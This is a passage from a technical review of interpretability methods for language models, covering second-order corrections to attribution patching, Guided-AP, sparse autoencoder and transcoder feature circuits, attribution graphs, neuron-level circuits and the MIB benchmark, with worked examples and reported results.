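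If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most $L_3$ along the patch, the remainder is at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$. In the example, $L_3$ is 6 and this bound is 1. Halving the patch divides the second-order term by about four but the bound on the remainder by eight, so the correction works best for small patches. When Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$ from three points along each patch, the bound held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Some violations are expected because three points can miss where the Hessian changes fastest.

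### Curvature at the component and beyond it

For a neuron, the second-order error can arise in two places. Let $z$ be the neuron's input, $f$ its activation function, and $G$ the metric as a function of the neuron's output, so that $M(z) = G(f(z))$. Differentiating twice gives

$$M''(z) = G'(f(z))\,f''(z) + G''(f(z))\,f'(z)^2$$

The term with $f''$ comes from the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the term with $G''$ from the curvature of the rest of the network, including later attention, neurons and normalization.

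Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the whole network, $M''$, with the local curvature, $f''$, in three model families. $M''$ was 2 to 66 times $f''$, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with $\tfrac{1}{2}f''(z)\,\delta^2$ produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. They conclude that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. Fixes at the component, in which they include AtP* and GIM, would therefore leave most of that error.

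For neurons, this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the local correction they describe leaves out the factor $G'$. Two neurons with the same bend would get the same correction even if one strongly affected the answer and the other had no effect. The correlation could therefore be low even if every later layer were linear. In their own measurements on Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for neurons read before the activation function and 4.3% for neurons read after it. Patching at either point has the same measured effect, so most of the 35.2% probably comes from the activation function.

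The conclusion holds for attention heads. A head's output enters the residual stream through a fixed matrix, so this step is linear and any error must arise later in the network.

### Hessian-vector products

The Hessian of a vector with 768 numbers has 589,824 entries, but the correction needs only the product $H\delta$, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the activation moves along the patch. Backpropagation can compute this Hessian-vector product without ever building the matrix:

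1. Compute the gradient of $M$ with respect to the activation, and keep a record of the operations that produced it.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient with $\delta$, which gives a single number.
3. Backpropagate from that number to get $H\delta$.
4. Take the dot product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$, halve it, and add it to the first-order estimate.

In theory, a Hessian-vector product takes about as much compute as four evaluations of the function. In a benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, computing one in JAX took two to three times as long as computing a gradient. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for two transformer models.

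The second-order correction can overshoot when a patch is large. Suppose $M = 1 - e^{-a}$, which rises and then levels off, and a patch moves $a$ from 0 to 3. The true change is 0.95 and the first-order estimate is 3. The second-order term is −4.5, so the corrected estimate is −1.5, which has the wrong sign and a larger error than the first-order estimate.

Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into $K$ equal steps and recompute the gradient and the Hessian-vector product at the start of each. For $a^3$ with two steps, the step from 1 to 1.5 contributes 2.25 and the step from 1.5 to 2 contributes 4.5. The total is 6.75, so the error falls from 1 to 0.25. Each step is $1/K$ as long as the whole patch, so its error is about $1/K^3$ of the original error, and the $K$ errors add up to about $1/K^2$ of it. Five steps give 6.96 for $a^3$ and 0.88 in the example that overshot.

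They tested the method on attention heads, measuring the error over the top five heads as in their test of GIM:

| Model and task | Prompts | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 100 | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 50 | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 200 | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 280 | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
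| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 55 | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 55 | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 55 | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |

Five steps removed more than 80% of the error on IOI in GPT-2 and Llama. On IOI in Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, which Zhang and Wang attribute to overshooting on unusually large patches. Five steps undid this increase but left most of the original error.

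The method barely helps with factual recall, and curvature alone does not easily explain why. Integrated gradients along one head's own path should converge to the exact effect of patching that head, yet with ten steps its error was still 63.91% in Pythia-410M and 40.57% in Gemma-2-2B, almost the same as for the five-step correction. If the only problem were that the steps were too coarse, we would expect the two methods' errors to differ. Their agreement suggests that both methods had nearly converged, but to something other than the measured effect. Both may have stepped over a sharp bend, or the intervention they estimate may differ from the one that produced the reference values.

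### The reliability score

The second-order term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as its size relative to the first-order estimate $\hat\Delta$:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. In the cubic example, both terms are 3, so the score is 1.

They tested how well the score identified bad estimates, meaning those off by more than 50%, on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the estimates, including 89% of the bad ones (recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (precision). These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, and about 3% of those that the score passed, so the score is more useful for ruling out large errors than for identifying them. The AUC was 0.70, but it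 rose above 0.97 when they left out the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest effects.

Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 ranks 7th on IOI by measured effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th because its first-order estimate was 0.174, while the measured effect is 0.765. The head's score of 1.32 flags it clearly. A one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404, which is still only about half the true effect but moves the head up to 12th place. Correcting every head this way raised the overlap with the true top 20 from 95% to 100%.

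The estimate for a saturated attention weight is harder to correct. In the earlier example, where a patch moves $z$ from 8 to −2, the weight falls by 0.88 and the first-order estimate is −0.003. The reliability score of 5 flags the estimate, but one correction step brings it only to −0.02, and five steps bring it to −0.95. The score can also miss an error completely. A sigmoid has no curvature at $z = 0$, so a patch from 0 to 10 has a score of zero, although the first-order estimate is 2.5 and the true change is 0.5.

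### One product for each component, or one for all

An exact patch takes one forward pass. The correction's two backward passes take about as much compute as four forward passes, so correcting a single head takes more compute than measuring it exactly. The correction saves compute only if one Hessian-vector product can be used to correct many components.

Zhang and Wang describe such a version, which joins the patch differences of all heads into one long $\delta$ and then reads off each head's part of the result. But head $i$'s part of the correction is

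$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i}\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

and the sum over $j$ reflects what happens when the other heads move too. Take $M = ab$, with both inputs going from 1 to 2. Patching $a$ alone raises $M$ by exactly 1, as the gradient predicts. The joined product adds 0.5 to that estimate, which makes it wrong. The corrected scores for $a$ and $b$ now sum to 3, which is the effect of patching both.

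This extra term can be large. For IOI in Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues calculated the ratio of each head's combined curvature with the other heads to its own curvature. The median ratio was 5.8 when they included 32 heads and 77 when they included all 1,152.

The June paper's compute figures seem to mix the two versions. In its comparisons, it counts two backward passes per head for each prompt, but it reports correcting all components of Pythia-410M in 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching. It rules out integrated gradients on Llama-3.1-8B because each task would take about 25 GPU-days, yet it reports five-step corrections on the same model, which by its own count need as many backward passes as integrated gradients.

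### Guided-AP

An exact patch measures a component's true effect and therefore the error in its estimate. If errors follow a pattern, a few exact patches can improve the unchecked estimates too. Zhang and colleagues found two such patterns. On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign, and across prompts for one task, a given component tends to have similar errors.

For a single prompt, Guided-AP takes exact measurements of 256 neurons per layer. It draws 64 of them evenly from eight groups, ranging from the smallest estimates to the largest, and the other 192 are the neurons with the largest estimates. It adds the median error of the 64-neuron sample to every unmeasured estimate. If five sampled errors are −0.30, −0.03, −0.02, −0.02 and 0.01, the median is −0.02, while the −0.30 pulls the mean down to −0.072.

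The main baseline measured only the neurons with the largest estimates, using the same running time as Guided-AP. On 100 prompts per task in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had 17% less error than this baseline on IOI, 20% less on subject-verb agreement, and 26% less on factual recall. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B.

Zhang and colleagues also timed several methods on 30 of the Gemma prompts for each task. For IOI, the table gives the total error as a share of the total size of the true effects:

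| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| One-step Hessian correction, 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Five-step Hessian correction, 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Exact patches for all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.24 |

Patching every neuron exactly was faster than correcting 256 of them in five steps. The timings partly reflect the implementation. In a separate test on attention heads, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches, but the patches ran in batches of 16 while the products ran one at a time.

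The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled the error on IOI in Gemma. The errors also only tend to share a sign, and at least three-quarters of them had the same sign in roughly half of the combinations of prompt and layer. Guided-AP adds the same number to every unmeasured estimate, so it cannot change their order. It makes the estimates more accurate but doesn't help find a neuron that attribution patching has ranked too low.

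The version for many prompts corrects each attention head's average effect on a task. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact patches on 50 prompts, concentrating on heads with large estimates, and added each measured head's average error to its average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual recall, this lowered the error of the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, although they had measured fewer than a fifth of the heads. The baseline was uncorrected attribution patching, which is easier to beat than the baseline in the single-prompt tests.

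On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52%, probably because it measures a head mainly on prompts where the head's estimate is large. Suppose a head's estimate is 0.3 too low on a quarter of the prompts and exact on the others, so its average is 0.075 too low. If all its measurements come from that quarter, Guided-AP adds 0.3 to the average, which is then 0.225 too high, three times the original error. A correction helps only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the size of the true average error.

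Learning these corrections also takes time. Where they helped, they would have to be used on roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for that time. For an analysis of 100 prompts, using the same compute for exact patches was better in every setting.

### Effects of patching several components

Both papers try to predict what happens when a researcher patches one component and lets the rest of the model respond. If two components change together, the effect also includes an interaction:

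$$\Delta_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j + \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j + \dots$$

Zhang and Wang set these cross terms aside because most circuit-discovery tools rank components by their separate effects. Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate separate effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit. More accurate scores can still lead to better circuits. In five of six tests on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, circuits built from the five-step correction's edge scores did better than those from EAP and EAP-IG on both of the benchmark's measures.

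Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that with more than two components, every subset of them has an interaction term. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit therefore have about 67 million terms. The interactions can also be large, which is why ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small does less damage than ablating only the circuit. Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated.

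*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that scores sets of heads instead of single ones. The paper first shows how misleading exact patches can be for the IOI circuit. Patching the backup name movers has an effect of 0.74, while patching the primary name movers has an effect of only 0.14, because later heads compensate. When the researchers held some of the later heads at their clean values, the primary heads had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

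Their algorithm, JuntaLearner, patches random sets of heads while holding random selections of later heads fixed, and gradually favors the heads whose sets have the largest effects. Across five tasks and three models, it was better than EAP and EAP-IG at finding heads whose removal damages one task and spares others, and at least as good as exact patches of single heads. It has to run the model with real patches at every training step. Because it can hold later heads fixed, its scores do not predict the effect of an ordinary patch, in which those heads respond.

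## Attribution over learned features and attribution graphs

Even an exact score for an attention head or neuron explains little if that component does several unrelated jobs. Researchers call such components polysemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) recalls two findings that shaped this view. One neuron in an early vision model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a 2023 study of a one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

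Superposition is the usual explanation for why a neuron takes part in many concepts. A model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons may spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore trained separate networks to find directions in activation space that each stand for one concept. They call these directions features and score them instead of neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

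A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each direction $v_i$ is fixed, and the feature's activation $f_i(x)$ is the amount of that direction in $x$. The vector $b$ is constant, and the error term $\epsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimizes the error together with a penalty on the features' activations, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero on any given input.

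Attribution patching needs no new theory here, because $x$ is a plain sum of its parts. If a patch changes a feature's activation from $f_i$ to $f'_i$ and the error from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon'$, the estimates are

$$\text{score}_i = (f'_i - f_i)\,(\nabla_x M \cdot v_i), \qquad \text{score}_\epsilon = \nabla_x M \cdot (\epsilon' - \epsilon)$$

These scores add up to the attribution patching score of $x$ itself, so features divide the total estimate for a layer into parts that may be easier to interpret, but they don't correct that total.

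MLP layers make it hard to trace how one feature affects another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that an SAE feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Their alternative, the transcoder, predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input using a small number of active features, whereas an SAE reconstructs the output from the output itself. The effect of one transcoder feature on a later one then includes a fixed dot product between the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later one reads.

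### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its input had dimensions, but the reconstruction errors still made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. They kept each error term as a separate component alongside the features, so that the decomposed model computes exactly what the original does.

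Dropping the errors would have greatly changed the model. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream usually made the model predict about as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

The main test was subject-verb agreement, with pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent". Marks and colleagues scored every feature and error term at each token position. Attribution patching was accurate for most of them but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so they switched to averaging the gradient over ten points between the two activations. They kept the components whose scores passed a threshold, then scored and filtered the edges between them in a similar way. (Edges between features have an extra source of error.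 Zhang and Wang point out that the SAE's encoder is itself nonlinear and so adds curvature, though they did not measure how much.)

To check a circuit, Marks and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside it, starting at layer 2. They left earlier components intact because these mostly respond to specific words, which can differ in the held-out sentences. Fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved most of the model's performance, whereas the same method needed about 1,500 neurons to preserve half. Ablating just a few of the circuit's components destroyed the model's performance on the task, but it took hundreds of neurons to have the same effect.

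This comparison favors the features in two ways. First, an error term is a whole vector, which can carry far more information than one neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error terms from the circuits, performance dropped severely, though removing only the error terms of the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. Second, their "neurons" are the individual coordinates of vectors such as an MLP's output, and each is a weighted sum of all the layer's neurons in the usual sense.

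Small circuits are easier to read but account for less of the model's behavior. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 components remained, few enough to label by hand. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the relative clause and help move information about the subject to the end of the clause, where the model needs it. This circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

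Marks and colleagues also used features to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier, in a procedure they call SHIFT. The classifier, built on a language model, had to distinguish professors from nurses, but in its training data everyone in one profession was male and everyone in the other was female, so the data did not indicate whether it should learn profession or gender. They found the features that affected its output by estimating the effect of setting each feature to zero. A person then looked at what each of these features responded to, and they ablated those that had nothing to do with profession.

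The table gives accuracy on balanced data, where 50% on gender means the classifier's answers no longer predict gender better than chance. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on its worst combination of gender and profession.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
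| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining came close to the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced data. Marks and colleagues also made an equivalent edit to neurons, as an upper bound on what neurons could achieve, but it reached only 41.5% accuracy for the worst group.

### Attribution graphs and the replacement model

The scores between features in sparse feature circuits are approximations, because the model's nonlinear steps lie between the features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) removed those steps by building a second model in which the direct effects between features are linear. It did this for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024.

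Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so easy cases do not inflate this figure.

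Since 50% is too low for studying the original model, they also build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original on the prompt and record its attention weights, its normalization divisors, and the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction. The local model holds these values fixed and adds the differences back as error terms, so its activations and logits on that prompt match the original's exactly.

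The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. A feature $t$ adds up its inputs to a total $h_t$, outputs that total if it exceeds the threshold, and otherwise outputs zero. If an earlier feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its edge to $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of $h_t$ with respect to $a_s$, with everything nonlinear between them frozen. An edge is therefore gradient times activation. The sum for $h_t$ also includes edges from the prompt's tokens and from error terms. The attribution graph consists of all these edges, together with those that lead to the output logits.

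Suppose two earlier features have activations of 4 and 2, their weights to $t$ are 0.5 and −0.25, and an error term contributes 0.3. The edges are 2, −0.5 and 0.3, so $h_t$ is 1.8. If the threshold is 1, the feature is active. Setting the first feature to zero lowers $h_t$ by exactly 2, the value of its edge, to −0.2. The feature's activation falls by only 1.8, because it can't go below zero. The edges give exact direct effects on $h_t$ in the local replacement model, but even in that model, if an intervention pushes a feature across its threshold, the change in the feature's activation can differ from the edge values.

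The edges are only approximate for the original model. Even though the replacement matches the original on one prompt, it may not respond to changes in the same way. Changing an activation in the original also changes its attention weights and divisors. As with RelP's attention rule, freezing the attention weights leaves out effects that pass through a head's queries and keys, so the graph includes what information a head moves but not why the head attended where it did.

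The cross-layer design can also merge features from several layers. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1. The per-layer graph also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers, an interaction missing from the cross-layer graph. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the original model works in several steps.

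### Error terms and tests in the original model

Error terms have no incoming edges, so any path traced back from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error term. To measure how much influence comes from each, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges, rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, and add up the strengths of all paths. In an example graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from tokens and 39% came from error terms. With per-layer transcoders, only 37% came from tokens.

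A more lenient measure is the share of direct input to the important nodes that does not come from error terms. The two kinds of transcoder scored nearly the same on it, at 80% and 78%. Per-layer graphs probably did worse on the stricter measure because their paths are longer (3.7 steps on average, compared with 2.3), and each extra step is another chance to reach an error term.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graphs before reading them. Pruning usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and the remaining graph explains about a fifth less of the model's behavior. The researchers then group similar features by hand and test the resulting hypotheses by changing features in the original model.

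For one prompt, 36 + 59, Haiku's graph had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. Reversing the sign of the features for the 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit path but left the other mostly intact, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. Reversing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91. Adding the remaining last digit to itself would explain the 98 (9 + 9 = 18) but not the 91 (6 + 6 = 12).

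Ameisen and colleagues also ran tests across many features. They ablated one feature, measured the change in a later one, and compared that change with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which, but a poorer guide to the size of the effects. One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the original model and the local replacement model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew with each layer, and the changes diverged much more in size than in direction. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct the MLPs better, did somewhat worse on this test.

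In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues also held the original model's attention weights fixed while they changed its features. This is a fair test of a graph that leaves out changes in attention, but it cannot show how much those changes would have mattered.

### Circuits of neurons

Transcoders and SAEs take a lot of compute to train, and their reconstructions contain errors. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features clearly outperformed neurons, but their comparison used only neurons whose activations passed a threshold. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody had run the same gradient-based tracing on ordinary neurons. They ran it on Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model than Marks and colleagues had studied, using the same agreement sentences.

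Most of the earlier gap between neurons and features came from scoring the coordinates of the MLP's output. When Arora and colleagues instead scored the neurons inside the MLP, just before the final matrix mixes them, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages concepts to line up with single neurons but not with single output coordinates.

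Replacing the ten-step path average with RelP's modified gradient closed the rest of the gap, making the neuron circuits about as small as the circuits of SAE features. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's ability to choose the right verb. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusions.

Even a small set of neurons can have many connections. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 edges between them to reach faithfulness above 80%. They think a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret without automatic grouping and labeling.

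They also looked at how an instruction-tuned version of the same model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons. Using automatically generated descriptions, they picked out 23 and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched those Anthropic had found with transcoder features in Haiku. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for all but one of the groups, and the changes fit the group's supposed role. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

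Agreement sentences follow fixed templates, and neuron circuits are much less stable on more varied tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani took the highest-scoring 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples of a task, then measured what share of each example's set recurred in at least half of the examples. For heads and MLP layers, the median share across models and tasks was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP. For neurons, it was about 4% with either method.

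But circuits of heads and MLP layers were barely specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Ablating a neuron circuit damaged its own task far more than other tasks. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that feature circuits are neither consistent nor specific, although we might expect features to combine the advantages of both kinds of circuit.

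### What a neuron contributes

A circuit's size doesn't show whether its parts are interpretable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, revisit the idea that neurons mix unrelated concepts by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. These topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John". An automatic description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

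In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also meant roughly the same thing in most layers. Facts were harder to attribute to single neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. However, the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact.

These results matter for attribution because a neuron's score on a prompt measures what it contributes to the output on that prompt. A neuron that fires in several unrelated contexts can still have an interpretable score on one prompt, as long as it contributes one thing at a time. The evidence depends on the J-lens, a tool for translating a neuron's output into words, which averages gradients over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some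 positions corrupt this average, and they propose an improved version of the J-lens.

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire go further. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. He blames many older results on weak tools and flawed architectures. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neurons in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

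inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, used the same 2.9% limit on 23 models from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

This does not contradict the circuits of 200 neurons, because the tests require the remaining neurons to preserve different things. The verb circuits only have to preserve the difference between two logits, and mean ablation keeps whatever the sentences have in common. The loss, by contrast, depends on everything that helps predict the next token. The sparse circuits are therefore good evidence that neurons can explain a narrow contrast between prompts, but not that a few hundred neurons could explain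 all of a model's processing of a sentence.

### Control and mechanism

The main objection to this work is that changing a feature can control a model's behavior even if the model does not normally use that feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes this distinction between control and normal use central and describes a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues.

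Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $u$ and $v$. On one prompt $u$ is 1 and on another it is −1, but no later layer reads it. Later layers add $v$ to $M$, but $v$ is zero on every real input, so the model normally produces its answer without using either coordinate. Now take a feature whose direction points equally along $u$ and $v$. Patching in this feature's value from the other prompt moves the activation from (1, 0) to (0, −1), so $M$ falls by 1. Gradient times difference predicts this fall exactly, which shows that an attribution score can correctly predict a patch's effect and still mislead about how the model normally produces its answer.

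Replacing an activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction can also mislead researchers, because it deletes the error term, and the measured effect then combines the edit with that deletion. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference that the edit makes to the original activation, which leaves the error in place. But the resulting activation may still be one that no real input would produce.

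Interpretable descriptions are not enough to answer the objection either. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite tests in which SAEs trained on models with randomized weights sometimes scored similarly on interpretability to SAEs trained on real models. Successful steering doesn't show which kind of unit is right, because several kinds work. In a benchmark on controlling the language in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replies, a plain difference between average activations scored 84.5 and the equivalent method with SAE features scored 42.3, although the two methods used different layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that the output vectors of single neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do.

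Interventions give better evidence when they change the intermediate steps as predicted, as well as the final answer. In the addition example, suppressing one number's last digit disrupted the later last-digit features but left the features for the size of the answer mostly intact. A direction that worked only through a dormant route would be unlikely to reproduce this pattern. In the Dallas example, two methods also agreed, since neurons in one model and transcoder features in another led to the same intermediate steps. SHIFT is weaker evidence about mechanism, though the fall in gender accuracy to near chance suggests that the classifier had relied on the features that Marks and colleagues removed.

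Dormant routes are less of a problem for neurons. If $u$ and $v$ in the example are neurons, patching either one from the other prompt correctly shows no effect, because later layers don't use $u$, and $v$ has the same value on both prompts. The false result appears only when a feature's direction mixes the two. Setting $v$ by hand to a value it never takes would still change the answer.

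## Tests of gradient scores against measured interventions

Researchers test whether gradient scores match the size of the effects measured by intervention, whether the top-scoring components have the largest measured effects, whether a circuit built from the scores preserves the model's behavior, and whether the analysis gives the same result on new data. Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another. For example, halving every score ruins the match in size but doesn't change the ranking or the circuit.

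### Effect sizes in two robot-control models

Attribution patching can be nearly exact in one model and useless in another that does a similar job. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested it on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They sampled 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks and corrupted the instructions in five ways: substituting a synonym, substituting a more general word, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an object that wasn't there, or deleting the instruction. For each layer in the part of the model that generates movements, they estimated how much patching the attention output would change the model's error in predicting the demonstrated movement. They then measured the change exactly for some of those layers.

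In GR00T, the estimated and measured effects had a correlation of 0.946 and a rank correlation of 0.972. In π0.5, they were 0.089 and 0.097, so the estimates matched neither the sizes nor the order of the measured effects. The p-values imply only about 60 comparisons for π0.5, so the true correlation could be weakly positive, but not close to GR00T's.

Instructions with reversed directions caused the worst errors. In four layers of π0.5, attribution patching predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects had the opposite sign and were far larger. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect a threshold or saturation. But leaving these instructions out raised the rank correlation only to 0.251 and hardly changed the ordinary correlation, so they don't fully explain the poor match between predicted and measured effects. The other estimates for π0.5 also tended to be too small. The paper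 describes this as worst in the early layers in one place and in the later layers in another, so it doesn't settle whether distance from the output is the cause.

The models' designs may matter. Language reaches GR00T's movement generator through separate attention layers, whereas π0.5's generator shares its attention layers with the model that reads the instruction. The two models differ in other ways too, so comparing them can't separate the possible causes.

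### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers studying circuit discovery long chose their own tasks and measures, which made their results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark used in earlier sections to compare circuits. Its tasks include IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and grade-school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Entrants submit scores or circuits, and the benchmark tests the circuits on prompts that the entrants can't see.

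Let $C_k$ be a circuit with a proportion $k$ of the model's edges, and let $f(C_k)$ be its faithfulness. The benchmark's two measures, which an earlier section described in words, are the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD):

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR is higher for circuits that do the task well, and CMD is lower for circuits that behave like the full model. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and join the points with straight lines. A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness at every size up to 50% of the edges would have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random circuits score about the same.

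The integral weights every percentage of edges equally, so circuits with fewer than 1% of the edges account for only about 1% of its range. Most circuits that people can read are that small. The 68-edge Greater-Than circuit that ACDC found, for instance, has about 0.2% of GPT-2 small's edges. A good score on this benchmark is therefore only weak evidence that a method finds good small circuits.

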